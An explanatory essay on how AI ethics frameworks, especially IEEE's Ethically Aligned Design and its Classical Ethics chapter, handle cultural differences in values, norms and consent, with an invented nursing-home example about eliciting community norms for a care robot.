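# How AI ethics frameworks handle cultural differences in values

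## What are AI ethics frameworks, and in what ways do values differ between cultures?

An AI ethics framework is a published set of principles, sometimes with procedures, for building and using artificial intelligence. Many kinds of organisations began to issue them in the late 2010s. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* covers 112 frameworks from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019.

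Professional bodies, international organisations, governments and companies all write AI ethics frameworks. IEEE, an international association of engineers, issued the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles the same year, and two United Nations agencies, UNESCO and the World Health Organization, issued their own texts in 2021. Campaign groups also contribute, sometimes as critics. The guidance listed in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) includes an Amnesty International statement titled "Ethical AI Principles Won't Solve a Human Rights Crisis". A report for the Council of Europe (2020), a human rights organisation of European states, found that most issuers were in Europe, North America and Asia.

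Most frameworks are not legally binding. Lawyers call them soft law, which the legal scholar Gary Marchant described to the Carnegie Council (2021) as a substantive commitment that government cannot directly enforce. A technical standard is more exact than a guideline. It is a specification that an assessor can check a product or process against. For example, one of IEEE's guiding principles is that people should always be able to discover the basis of a system's decision, and its later transparency standard, IEEE 7001, breaks that aim into testable levels. Companies usually adopt standards voluntarily, unless a contract or law requires them to.

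Courts and regulators enforce laws such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Of the international instruments that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys, only the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is binding, and its obligations are principles that each state must implement through its own legislation. The OECD's text, which has 47 adherents, is non-binding "soft law", as are those of the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

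According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), societies cannot leave the protection of human rights to ethics principles that are non-binding and often too abstract to give detailed guidance. The criticism is fair, but abstraction also helps explain how so many governments could sign the same text, because endorsing "fairness" commits a government to little in any particular case.

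### Values, principles and norms

A value is something people consider important, such as privacy or harmony, but it does not specify what to do in a given case. A norm is a rule of conduct that a community expects its members to follow in a given situation. A principle is more specific than a value but less specific than a norm. It is a general requirement in a framework, such as transparency, that someone has to interpret before applying it.

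IEEE distinguishes values from norms because engineers have little idea how to write values such as "security" or "fairness" into a machine, but they can observe norms in behaviour and express them as obligations and prohibitions. One of IEEE's examples of a norm is "Do not stand too close to people". To follow it, a robot needs a specific distance, which may differ between communities.

Privacy illustrates all three levels: value, principle and local norm. Suppose a team wants health data from villagers in northern Ghana to train a diagnostic system. The principle that protects their privacy is "obtain consent", but it leaves open whom to ask, in what order and in what form. Local norms answer those questions. Drawing on field projects across rural Ghana, Appiah (2021) reported in *Gurus and Griots* that researchers must win the approval of the household head, often the oldest man, before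 they invite other members to take part. Among the Kassena, Nankana and Talensi peoples, the head may not even speak to the researchers at the first meeting. A younger relative takes the request to him, and he considers it overnight and consults the ancestors and the other adults.

A research ethics committee in Europe might share the villagers' concern for privacy, agree that consent is necessary, and still object to the norm of asking the head first. Doing so reduces privacy, since he learns whom the researchers want to recruit. It also puts pressure on the individual, and Appiah concedes that people may be more willing to agree once the head has said yes. Two groups can therefore share a value and a principle but disagree about the norm. Because most frameworks stop at principles, such a disagreement can go unnoticed until a system reaches the people it is meant for.

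### Four kinds of difference

"Cultures have different values" can mean at least four things, and arguments about AI ethics often slide between them.

In the most literal sense, values differ when one group prizes something that another does not. Convincing examples are surprisingly hard to find. One much-discussed candidate, covered at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), comes from within the United States. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett argued in 1996 that many white Southerners live by a culture of honour, which permits harsh retaliation for small insults. They traced it to settlers from herding societies, where a reputation for violence deterred cattle thieves. The philosopher John Doris and colleagues tentatively suggest that this difference might survive even if both sides knew all the facts. Sceptics answer that it might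 disappear if people examined their convictions more carefully.

More often, groups hold the same values but rank them differently. Two countries may both care about free speech and public order, but one may restrict the press for the good of the community where the other would not. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, draws a similar contrast between individual privacy in Europe and collective harmony in East Asia. The difference is one of emphasis, so Europeans may still value harmony and East Asians may still value privacy.

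People can also use the same word for a value and mean different things by it, as when warriors and pacifists both admire courage but have different acts in mind. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, finds the same with fairness, which may mean equity in a Western ethics of rights, social harmony in Confucian thought, and divine justice in Islamic jurisprudence. People from all three traditions could endorse a framework that includes "fairness", but they would partly be agreeing on the word rather than on its meaning.

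Finally, people may share a value and understand it in the same way, but apply it in different circumstances. Many rural Ghanaians cannot sign a consent form but know the thumbprint from elections, so Appiah suggests offering it as an alternative, which leaves the value of consent unchanged. Different beliefs about the facts can also lead people with the same value to act differently. In Gabon and the Gambia, some people believe that blood is a living, spiritual part of a person and that others could use a sample in charms to harm the donor. Someone who refuses a blood test for this reason may care about safety as much as the researcher does.

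Each of these differences calls for a different response. If only circumstances differ, a designer can change the procedure and keep the principle. If a word has two meanings, the drafters need to say which one they intend. If cultures rank values differently, the problem is harder, because someone has to decide whose ranking prevails. If one culture lacks a value altogether, there may be no shared principle to interpret.

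Real cases do not always fit neatly into one category. Appiah compares the local sense of duty to others with the place of individual rights in Western ethics, which makes the Ghanaian practice of asking the household head look like a difference in how values are ranked. But he also defends chiefs, elders and household heads as a safeguard against exploitation and deception. On that reading, the villagers value what the ethics committee values and protect it in the way their circumstances allow. The practice might then matter less to them once they had other protection they trusted, whereas it would matter just as much if the difference were in ranking.

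### Universalism, relativism and pluralism

Universalism is the view that some moral principles hold for everyone, whatever their culture. Moral relativism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines the version relevant here as the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. The dispute is much older than AI. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

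Relativism in this sense is a much stronger claim than that cultures disagree, and their disagreement does not prove it. Some disagreements are only apparent, as with the thumbprint. In others, one side may be mistaken because it lacks information or is swayed by self-interest or prejudice. Scientists also disagree, yet few people conclude that facts such as the age of the Earth vary by country. Even if some moral disputes had no rational solution, relativism would be only one possible explanation. A sceptic could say that nobody knows the answer, and other philosophers hold that moral judgements cannot be true or false.

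Relativists can reply with Wong's (1998) point in *Descriptive relativism* that different conditions explain some disagreements but hardly those over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or whether to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. People who know the same facts still disagree on these questions. Diversity therefore gives some reason to doubt universalism, and how much depends on how many disputes are like these. Philosophers have not settled how many are, partly because they cannot agree on what would count as a mistake.

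Relativism's apparent respect for other cultures attracts many people, but is a doubtful reason to hold the view. If moral truth depends on a society's own standards, and those standards favour imposing its ways on its neighbours, then a relativist has to grant that doing so is right by that society's standards, while a universalist can condemn it outright.

Universalism allows rules to differ between societies. Someone who judges marriage customs by their consequences might hold that polygamy is right in one society, where it does good, and wrong in another, where it does harm. Both judgements could be true for everyone, because each is about a particular set of conditions. Under the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, investigators may consult family members or community leaders where appropriate, but may not enrol an adult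 who is capable of consenting and has not freely agreed. Whether researchers consult the head of a household can therefore vary from place to place, but a local norm that let the head consent on another capable adult's behalf would break the rule.

Ethical pluralism is the view that several moral traditions can be reasonable at once, within limits. Coeckelbergh traces its use in information technology ethics to Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, who wanted to avoid both a relativism in which anything goes and a universalism that imposes Western norms on everyone else. Ess and Capurro look for common ground through dialogue between cultures. Other pluralists hope for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for reasons drawn from their own traditions.

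The phrase "within limits" makes pluralism hard to define, because a pluralist who sets no limits becomes a relativist and one who sets many is hard to tell from a universalist. Wong's later work, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism, shows how blurred the borders are. He calls himself a relativist and thinks there is more than one true morality, but he also holds that human nature rules some moralities out. For instance, he thinks any adequate morality must support social cooperation. In his view, true moralities can share values such as individual rights and social utility but differ over which comes first.

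### The trouble with "Western", "Eastern" and "culture"

In the introduction to *Ethically Aligned Design*, IEEE classifies Aristotle and Kant as "Western" ethics, Shinto, Confucianism and the school of Mo as "Eastern", and Ubuntu as "African". These labels are convenient, but they group together opposing views. Aristotle bases ethics on character and the good life, while Kant bases it on duty. In ancient China, the followers of Mo criticized the Confucians for teaching people to care more for their own families than for strangers.

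Three non-Western traditions come up often in writing about AI. Ubuntu, from sub-Saharan Africa, holds that a person is a person through other people, and it puts community before the individual. Confucian ethics centres on harmonious relationships and cultivating one's own character, and it attaches particular duties to roles such as parent and child. Buddhist ethics aims to relieve suffering through compassion and restraint from harm, and most Buddhist schools deny that there is a permanent self. Writers often group such views as relational ethics because they start from relationships rather than the individual. The label is a useful shorthand, but it covers distinct doctrines. For example, a Confucian's duties depend heavily on who the other person is, while Buddhist compassion is meant to reach every being that can suffer.

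The word "culture" also hides disagreement. People belong to a nation, a religion, a generation and a sex at the same time, and the values of these groups may conflict. People also move between countries. *Engaging Sub‐Saharan African Migrants in Social and Health Studies in Australia* reports that husbands in some of the communities studied expect a say in whether their wives take part in research. The researchers have never made the husband's approval a formal step, because doing so would enforce expectations that belong to other settings and legal systems.

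Even within one village, the person who states a norm may not speak for everyone who lives under it. *Gendered negotiations for research participation in community-based studies* (Kamuya, Molyneux and Theobald, 2017) examines two medical studies on the Kenyan coast, where consent began with the male head of the household. Women often deferred to him openly. Some participants then avoided follow-up visits and gave plausible excuses, a tactic the researchers call "silent refusals". Eleven women and five men took part in the team's discussions with whole households, but the women said little. For the second study, the team met men and women separately.

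## How was IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design written, and what does it take from non-Western ethics?

*Ethically Aligned Design* (EAD) covers "autonomous and intelligent systems," a term it uses because it considers "AI" too vague. Volunteers wrote it in committees under the IEEE Standards Association, the part of IEEE that develops technical standards. They published drafts for comment in 2016 and 2017 and a First Edition in 2019. Many readers of the first draft found it too Western. IEEE responded by recruiting members from more countries and forming a committee on the world's ethical traditions, but those traditions had little visible effect on the principles.

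### From the first draft to the First Edition

IEEE published Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016 and invited public comments. More than a hundred experts in AI, law, ethics and policy wrote it in eight committees. The *Executive Summary* of that draft includes among its open issues that the values to build into a system "are not universal" but depend largely on the community and the task. It also lists the initiative's need for more members from developing nations.

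Readers sent in over 200 pages of comments. A year later, the organisers reported in IEEE's *Executive Summary* of Version 2 that many readers had found the first draft "fairly 'Western'" in outlook. This did not surprise them, since the first hundred members came largely from North America and the European Union. They had since added members from China, Korea, Japan, Brazil, Mexico, Russia, Iran, Thailand and Israel, and asked newer members to report on AI ethics in their regions. They had also set up the Classical Ethics committee, which covers long-established Western and non-Western traditions.

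These measures changed who took part and which subjects the document covered, but it is much harder to tell what became of any particular objection. IEEE intended to accept or review all the feedback directly, but the organisers wrote that the response had "(happily) overwhelmed" them.

Version 2 came out in December 2017 with thirteen sections instead of eight, and drew over 300 pages of comments. Both drafts called their recommendations "candidate" recommendations because the committees were still debating them. According to IEEE, reviewers of the First Edition checked that the chapters were mature and consistent with one another and with IEEE's policy statements, and also considered IEEE's need to stay neutral in areas where it might later become active. The word "candidate" was dropped after this review. Three committees, on autonomous weapons, extended reality and highly capable future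 AI, did not finish their chapters in time.

The Standards Association's Board of Governors endorsed the First Edition and offered it to governments, businesses and the public "for consideration", but it is not an official IEEE position. According to a note on its preparation, it does not necessarily incorporate every comment or reflect every contributor's views.

### What Japanese reviewers objected to

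One detailed record of objections from outside Europe and North America comes from Japan. In April and May 2017, Arisa Ema and Katsue Nagakura held workshops on Version 1 in Nagoya, Kyoto and Tokyo. Of the 44 participants, 23 were academics and the rest came from public bodies, industry, the media and elsewhere. The IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee's *IEEE Workshop in Japan 参加者からのコメント* (2017) lists their comments individually, without merging them into a single Japanese position. The organisers planned to take the comments to an IEEE meeting in Texas that June.

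The Japanese reviewers disagreed about universalism. A computing academic asked whether IEEE could set a standard while respecting diversity, since standards exist to narrow diversity. Someone from the media wondered whether countries with little awareness of human rights could join such an agreement. A scholar from the humanities or social sciences answered that everyone has to start from the United Nations declaration, because people with different values still need some common ground.

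One scholar also objected that IEEE's teaching on engineering ethics influences Japanese textbooks even though its values do not always suit Japan. For example, the scholar said that encouraging whistleblowing in the American way would be impossible there. This looks like a disagreement about norms, since American and Japanese engineers may both want to protect the public, and a principle such as accountability would not reveal it.

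Even the title caused trouble, because "aligned" could mean either in harmony with people and their surroundings or in line with moral values and principles. One participant suggested a Japanese expression for something familiar that fits in comfortably. The two readings would lead to different designs, since a robot could follow every rule and still fail to fit in.

Several participants also doubted the draft's emphasis on accountability. A computing academic thought current technology could not explain its decisions in words. Another compared AI with medicine, where people trust a drug because it reliably works, even if nobody can fully explain why. Someone from the public sector said companies were staying away because accepting so much accountability would hurt them.

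IEEE gave Ema a larger role, and by 2019 Ema was one of three people in charge of the initiative's global coordination. But the reviewers' influence on the text is difficult to find. In the First Edition, IEEE still starts from human rights and asks for an "unambiguous rationale" for all decisions, which is more than some of the Japanese researchers believed possible. One public-sector participant had asked IEEE to say which of the Japanese comments it adopted and which it did not, but the summary of Version 2 contains only the general list of changes described above.

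### Who took part

IEEE's totals for the number of contributors to the whole project vary. The board's 2019 resolution refers to more than a thousand experts, while IEEE (2023) refers to more than 700 volunteers. Neither figure is broken down by region, but the affiliations in the First Edition's committee lists and in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, which reproduces the comments on Version 2, give a rough idea of where contributors were based.

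| Group | People or entries listed | Affiliation outside Europe, the US and Canada | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Principles committee, 2019 | 22 | 4 | India, China, United Arab Emirates |
| Classical Ethics committee, 2019 | 26 | 7 | Thailand, Mexico, Taiwan, South Africa, Brazil, China |
| Commenters on Version 2 | 73 | 6 | India, Brazil, Israel, Australia |

These counts are minimums, because some entries give no location. Affiliation is also a poor guide to a person's outlook, since people move and nobody speaks for a whole tradition. Even so, the committee that wrote the principles had a narrower regional spread than the committee that wrote about traditions, with no listed affiliation in Africa or Latin America. Of the 73 entries for commenters, 16 are student groups at the University of Virginia, and none lists an affiliation in Africa or East Asia.

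In the comments, an engineer named Emil Vlad made an unusual proposal for handling cultural difference. He wanted developers to make systems as ethically neutral as possible and let users load the values they wanted as settings. He argued that a knife is neutral in this way and that its user bears the responsibility. This would spare engineers from choosing between cultures, but it would also let an abusive employer or government load its own values. The Classical Ethics committee assumes the opposite, that creators inevitably impose their values on what they design.

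### The eight General Principles

EAD's General Principles apply to every kind of system, including care robots and diagnostic software. EAD listed four in 2016, five in 2017 and eight in the First Edition.

| Principle | What it requires | First listed as a principle |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights | 2016 |
| Well-being | Treat increased human well-being as a primary measure of success | 2017 |
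| Data agency | Let individuals access and securely share their data and keep control of their identity | 2019 |
| Effectiveness | Provide evidence that the system works and suits its purpose | 2019 |
| Transparency | Make the basis of each decision discoverable | 2016 |
| Accountability | Provide an unambiguous rationale for decisions | 2016, as "responsibility" |
| Awareness of misuse | Guard against misuse and risks | 2016, as "education and awareness" |
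| Competence | Specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation needs, and make sure operators have them | 2019 |

The first principle rests on international law. IEEE cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Geneva Conventions and United Nations treaties on civil and political rights, children, women and people with disabilities. It says that human rights in this legal sense "provide a unilateral basis" for creating any system, meaning a basis that everyone is meant to share. States from every region have joined these treaties, so IEEE can appeal to an existing agreement without having to choose a philosophy.

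The principles accommodate cultural differences to some extent. Under human rights, IEEE recommends translating legal obligations into technical requirements in a way that allows for "diverse cultural norms". Under accountability, it asks designers to take account of different user groups' norms. In another chapter, it proposes that designers study a community's norms before deploying a system there.

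The General Principles chapter gives no guidance for cases where a norm and a principle conflict. In the villages of northern Ghana, for example, a designer would have to take account of the household head's authority over who takes part in research, but also protect each person's control over their own data, as the principle of data agency requires. EAD gives reasons for both, but the designer has to decide which takes priority.

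### The Western "monopoly" and Pak-Hang Wong's objection

The second of the Classical Ethics chapter's three parts opens with an issue titled "The Monopoly on Ethics by Western Ethical Traditions". The committee mainly wants to broaden the ethical foundations of "responsible innovation", an approach in which researchers and companies work with the rest of society, from the design stage onwards, to make a technology acceptable and desirable. These foundations are usually utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, deontology, which starts from duties, and virtue ethics, which starts from character. The committee wants to add Buddhist, Confucian and Ubuntu ethics.

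To explain why the monopoly matters, IEEE quotes a 2016 paper by Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology who sat on the committee. (He is not the Wong whose work on relativism came up earlier.) His argument concerns standards:

1. A standard for responsible innovation sets the criteria for joining the global network of research and innovation.
2. If the standard contains liberal democratic values, scientists whose local values conflict with them cannot meet it.
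3. The network then does not recognise those scientists as members.
4. As a result, responsible innovation that follows local values loses its legitimacy.

This can happen without anyone showing that the local values are mistaken. Suppose a standard for health data required developers to approach each adult privately before speaking to anyone else in the household. A team that went to the household head first would not meet the standard, and funders might call it irresponsible without asking how well its approach protected the villagers.

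The committee replies that liberal values grew out of conflicts between cultures and are meant to accommodate a wide range of differences. It also finds the label "Western" too broad, and it warns against treating all Western influence as colonial, since dominant ideas can still have value for people outside the tradition they came from. But it concedes that accommodation works better in theory than in practice, where a bias towards Western systems persists, "especially when it comes to standardization".

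The reply only partly succeeds. Liberal societies tolerate many ways of life, and a villager in one would be free to follow the household head's advice. But this tolerance usually depends on individuals being able to choose, and Pak-Hang Wong is concerned with communities that give individual choice less priority and so dispute that condition.

Wong's argument also has a gap, because some local values may deserve to lose their legitimacy. One comment from the Japanese workshops was that developers should not build AI on data from countries where contempt for women persists unless they correct the bias. A standard that ruled out such systems would delegitimise a local value, and many people would approve. Wong shows that standards exclude people, but he would need a further argument to show that a given exclusion is unjust.

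Jared Bielby, who chaired the committee, described its work in The World's *What can AI learn from non-Western philosophies?* as "a starting place" from which each culture or government might create its own version. If Wong is right, though, a local version helps its users only when the rest of the world accepts it as responsible, and the chapter includes no proposal for gaining that acceptance. The committee leaves people who work outside the dominant values to find "alternative methods" of accommodating different value systems. It formally recommends discussing responsible innovation from a wider range of traditions, with special attention to the idea of "relationship", which it believes many of them share.

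### Buddhist, Ubuntu and Shinto ethics

Three traditions have their own sections. In the 2017 draft of the chapter, IEEE's *Classical Ethics in A/IS*, the committee promised to explore Confucianism as well, and it repeated the promise in the First Edition's introduction. But the First Edition has only passing references to Confucianism and no section on it, which is a serious gap given how much Confucian thought has influenced East Asia. An endnote says that future editions will cover Judaism and Islam.

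According to the committee, Buddhist ethics aims at liberation from suffering, and an action is good if it eventually leads there. The committee contrasts this with Western ethics, which it describes as questioning its own assumptions. It says Buddhists simply accept that liberation is good, and so places their ethics "in the camp of mores rather than scientifically led ethical discourse". It presents this as a form of respect, arguing that nobody should force Buddhism into a scientific mould.

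The committee treats Western ethics as a method of inquiry and Buddhism as a worldview. This is unfair to Buddhism and repeats the imbalance that the committee set out to correct. Buddhist schools have argued for centuries over what a self is and how suffering arises. Western theories also rest on premises that they cannot justify further, and a utilitarian may have little more to say in defence of happiness than a Buddhist has in defence of liberation. EAD adopts Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, as its ultimate goal without arguing for that choice in its introduction.

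The section's most useful idea is that Buddhists can defend privacy as protecting values that a society needs to function well. They cannot defend it as protecting a separate, lasting self, because they deny that such a self exists. A Buddhist and a Kantian might therefore support the same privacy rule but disagree about whether a person may trade their privacy away when doing so harms others. The committee does not develop this point. It recommends using Buddhist ideas of "proper relationships" alongside Western methods to think about how people and computers interact.

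The committee admits that there has been "very little research, if any at all" on Ubuntu and autonomous systems, so it borrows a question that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz asked about journalism: what duties follow from an ethic that focuses on the good of the community? For AI, the central question is how a system affects the community around it. By this test, a system that served each of its users well could still be wrong if it brought job losses and poverty to the place where they lived.

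The Ubuntu section is the most self-critical of the three. The committee worries that a community-based ethic could exclude people who do not belong or who fail to meet the community's standards. It asks whether they would then count as less than full persons and lose access to systems built for the community. But its recommendations are modest. It calls for more research on African ethics and AI, and its advice to designers, to work closely with users and target communities, is not specific to Ubuntu.

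**Shinto** is Japan's indigenous religion, in which everything has a spirit, including artificial things such as houses and robots. The committee connects this belief to Japan's robot culture and contrasts it with a Western tendency to regard artefacts as false or unnatural. IEEE recommends that people working on AI ethics explore Shinto as a representative example, though they may not be able to apply it directly.

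The section sets no rule or duty for designers. It discusses how people might see robots, which is closer to a difference in beliefs about the world than in values. It also generalises freely about the Japanese, quoting a book on their "harmonious feeling" for intelligent machines, although nobody on the committee lists a Japanese affiliation. By contrast, none of the comments that the IEEE Global AI Ethics Japan Committee collected mentions Shinto. Participants talked about accidents, liability, weapons and public fears of AI out of control, and one asked what IEEE would do for people who do not want a care robot. The 44 participants, most of them specialists, cannot represent Japan, but their comments show that a religious tradition may reveal little about what people in a country want from AI.

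The committee hopes to unite these traditions around "relationship", but the word means something different in each section. In the Buddhist section, an action is "relational" because its value depends on whether it leads to a goal, a definition that also makes utilitarianism relational. In the Ubuntu section, relationships are the ties that make someone a person and a member of a community. In the Shinto section, they are personal bonds between humans and machines. All three could influence a design, but a designer told only to respect relationships would not know which meaning to use.

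### Did these traditions change the principles?

Non-Western ethics seems to have had very little influence on the text of Ethically Aligned Design. The General Principles chapter of the First Edition doesn't mention Buddhism, Confucianism, Ubuntu or Shinto. IEEE added four principles after 2016, and none openly draws on these traditions. For well-being, IEEE relies on OECD guidelines and on the capability approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which measures well-being by what people are able to do and be. The nearest thing to a non-Western source is a 2012 report on happiness by the government of Bhutan, which appears in the reading list.

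Data agency is the clearest test of what the principles take from non-Western ethics, because it became a principle after the Classical Ethics committee had started work. IEEE recommends technology that lets each individual decide, case by case, who may process their data and for what purpose. The Buddhist section offers a different account of privacy, and an Ubuntu ethicist might want the community to have a say, but the principle includes neither idea. The chapter does not compare these alternatives, though there may be good reasons to give individuals control, particularly where families or states abuse their power.

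The introduction to the 2016 version of Ethically Aligned Design appealed only to Aristotle. The next year, IEEE added a sentence welcoming Western, Eastern and African ethical practices, with Shinto, Confucianism and Ubuntu as examples. The First Edition also names the school of Mo, but it makes Aristotle's idea the stated aim, adding in the preceding paragraph that "our goal should be eudaimonia".

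Even within the Classical Ethics chapter, the practical advice is largely Western. For machines that must follow moral rules, the committee prefers deontology and theories that judge actions by their results. A deontological machine would start with a few rules, such as "Don't lie!", and use software to deduce others. The committee accepts that this works best in closed worlds such as computer games, because in real life rules conflict and no system can take everything into account. A machine that judged results would have to predict an action's effects and decide whether they were good, which is difficult because what benefits most people may harm a minority. The committee considers most other modern approaches too human-centred for programming. It does not ask whether Buddhist or Ubuntu ethics could guide a machine.

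Members of the Classical Ethics committee may have persuaded colleagues in meetings in ways the published texts don't show, and some of the openness to cultural norms in other parts of EAD could be due to them. But engineers who read only the eight principles would not learn that IEEE had consulted these traditions.

### After 2019

IEEE continued its work largely through standards and related programmes. By the time of the First Edition, it had started fourteen standards projects on subjects such as transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias, and had launched a certification programme. IEEE names the EAD committees that inspired eight of the projects, and Classical Ethics is not among them. This is partly because the first three projects were under way before the Classical Ethics committee existed. Outside IEEE, the European Commission's expert group on AI named EAD as a major source of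 inspiration for its draft ethics guidelines.

In 2023 IEEE still described Ethically Aligned Design as a landmark report in three versions, the last from 2019. A planned edition covering Judaism and Islam had not appeared by then.

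## How are designers supposed to find and follow a community's norms?

The General Principles of *Ethically Aligned Design* leave open how a system should behave in a particular place. In a later chapter, on embedding values in autonomous and intelligent systems, IEEE proposes that designers study the people who will live with a system, build those people's norms into it and check that it follows them. In 2021, IEEE added a standard, IEEE 7000, for identifying the values of people affected by a product. Both methods suit a machine that does one job in one place but are much harder to apply to a chatbot that people use all over the world.

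### Why norms, and why a community's norms

IEEE chose norms because engineers can build them into a machine more easily than values. It expects a community's norms to reflect what the community values, so a machine that follows the norms should indirectly respect the values too.

Even with this shortcut, an engineer who wants to extend a norm to a new situation has to ask what the norm is for. Staff in a nursing home may knock before entering a bedroom because residents want privacy, or simply because it is polite to announce oneself. A robot that knocks satisfies both reasons. But if the robot can also detect movement through the wall, privacy gives a strong reason to object and politeness gives none, so the norm about knocking does not settle whether the robot should use that ability.

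IEEE considers a universal set of norms unrealistic, since families, towns and nations all follow different ones. Norms also vary with the task, so a care robot needs different ones from a self-driving car. But IEEE advises against tailoring a system completely to each user. Some tailoring is harmless, such as adjusting how a disabled person's kitchen is arranged or how often a care robot checks on a patient. However, if a racist user wants the robot to use derogatory language about other groups, IEEE holds that the wider community's norms should override that wish.

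Human rights are too general to specify how a robot should behave at a bedroom door, but IEEE insists that they limit which local norms designers may build in. Designers can find local laws easily because governments publish them, but IEEE says they should leave out any that violate humanitarian principles or the community's own moral principles. Suppose people in a care home expected a robot to serve men before women. Even if researchers documented this norm accurately, designers would have to reject it as discrimination.

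### From fieldwork to a working machine

IEEE first wants teams from several disciplines to use several methods to record the norms, spoken and unspoken, that apply to a given task in a given community. One study on its reading list used surveys and coordination games in a large financial company. In such a game, players typically earn money by guessing how most other players will judge an action, so their answers reveal what they think the shared norm is, not only their personal views. Researchers also have to find out which norm people put first when two conflict, and where people expect something different from a machine. For example, people expect a robot, but not a human colleague, to work without regular breaks.

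Engineers then have to build the norms into the machine. They can write explicit rules against which the system checks its plans, but a system built only this way cannot learn. They can instead let the system learn from experience what people accept, but it may learn things nobody wanted. IEEE also describes hybrids, in which a learning component proposes an action and a rule-based "gateway" checks it before the machine acts. The gateway can shut the machine down or limit what it does if it is about to break one of a few norms that designers have marked as inviolable. IEEE did not choose between these approaches in 2019 because research on them was still at an early stage.

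Before full deployment, people from every demographic group in the community should try the system in a safe setting. If evaluators have access to how the system makes decisions, they can sometimes prove mathematically that it will always meet a requirement. Otherwise, they can run it through test scenarios, including some that a "red team" designs to provoke it into breaking norms. Scenarios cover only a sample of what might happen, so IEEE asks evaluators to say how strong their evidence is.

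Designers have to keep studying a community's norms, because norms change and the first study will have missed some. IEEE suggests that a system compare people's behaviour with what its stored norms predict, ask for guidance when it is too uncertain, accept instruction from members of the community, and respond when they say it has broken a norm. An update might add a norm, change its priority or adjust a number, such as the distance that counts as too close. People must be able to see these changes. Sometimes a written record is enough, but sometimes a representative panel might vote on a change before it takes effect. IEEE warns that letting a system learn new norms without public or expert review does harm.

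Sometimes no available action satisfies every norm, and the machine cannot just stop, so it needs priorities. Some can be fixed in advance, since a prohibition on harming people usually outranks one on lying, while others depend on the situation. IEEE wants the system to document how it resolves each conflict and explain this to users, community representatives and outside evaluators, who can then discuss whether the resolution was right. This openness mainly helps with later conflicts. A robot that hears a resident fall behind a closed door has no time to consult a panel, so someone must already have decided whether safety comes before knocking.

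### An invented nursing home

Combining everyone's answers can hide the norms of a smaller group. In an invented example, researchers ask the 60 residents of a nursing home whether a care robot may enter their bedroom without knocking. In one cultural group, 36 of 45 residents (80%) accept this, but in the other only 3 of 15 (20%) do. Overall, 39 of the 60 residents (65%) accept it. A team that reported only this overall figure would conclude that the home has no objection, although 12 of the 15 people in the smaller group object.

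That conclusion would breach IEEE's requirement that the norms represent vulnerable and underrepresented groups as well as the dominant one. To meet that requirement, the team has to know that the groups exist and record which group each person belongs to. Interviewing a random sample would not be enough in a home this small, because twelve interviews would include about three people from the smaller group, too few to establish that it has its own norm.

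IEEE does not specify what representing a minority involves once researchers have found the disagreement. The team has at least four options:

| Rule for the robot | Residents it walks in on against their wishes | Residents it knocks for unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Never knock | 21 | 0 |
| Knock only for the smaller group | 9 | 3 |
| Always knock | 0 | 39 |
| Ask each resident | 0 | 0 |

Having the robot knock only for the smaller group assumes that people share their culture's typical preference, and it ignores the nine members of the larger group who also object to it entering without knocking, even though the policy looks culturally sensitive. Always knocking does little harm, unless it wakes people at night. Asking each resident works best, and it fits IEEE's view of harmless tailoring, since how a robot enters a room mostly affects the person inside.

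Individual settings don't help when everyone has to live with the same rule. If the residents were divided in the same way over whether the robot may record video in the dining room, someone would have to decide whether 21 objections outweigh 39 acceptances. The percentages would not settle this, because they don't measure how strongly residents feel. Many of the 39 might barely care, while some of the 21 might stop coming to meals.

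### What the procedure leaves open

The example treated the residents as the community. IEEE applies the word to anything from a single person to a country and offers no rule for choosing between them. The choice can change the result. If the home also had 30 staff who all wanted the robot to enter unannounced to check for falls, support would rise from 65% to 77% without any resident changing their mind. Staff and relatives have a legitimate interest in how the robot behaves, but the bedrooms it enters belong to the residents.

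A more serious difficulty is that researchers can establish what people do and expect, but not whether the practice is good. In the Kenyan studies described earlier, women often deferred openly to the male head, but some participants later made excuses to avoid follow-up visits. A researcher who watched only the first meeting would record deference as the local norm. An app that then asked the head for permission on everyone's behalf might increase his power, because software leaves less room for a polite excuse. Similarly, residents who never complain about staff walking in without knocking may accept the practice or may have given up on changing it.

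IEEE partly addresses this problem by relying on community feedback to reveal biases in the first assessment, and by using human rights to filter out the worst norms. But many norms that violate no one's rights still don't deserve to be enforced by a machine. Interviewing people about why they follow a norm, and whether they would keep it if they could choose, would help more than observation alone.

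IEEE leaves open who decides when a local norm conflicts with rights. It says that rights "must" constrain the norms in a system, but is less firm about disagreements between a community and the designers. It expects the outcome to favour local laws and norms often, but says a community may sometimes "have to be persuaded" to accept international law or humanitarian principles over racist or sexist practices. It does not explain what happens if persuasion fails. It suggests that "democratic processes may need to be developed" to settle these disagreements, but says it cannot present them in detail in the chapter.

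A guide meant for every country could hardly prescribe voting procedures, and many places already have residents' councils or ethics committees that could make these decisions. But democracy is an incomplete answer because the larger group in the nursing home could outvote the smaller one on every question, and rights exist partly to protect people from such majorities. IEEE would need to say which decisions are open to a vote and who makes the final decision on the others.

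### What IEEE 7000 adds

IEEE approved IEEE 7000 in June 2021, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. Unlike the chapter on norms, the standard starts from values and gives engineers a way to turn them into technical requirements.

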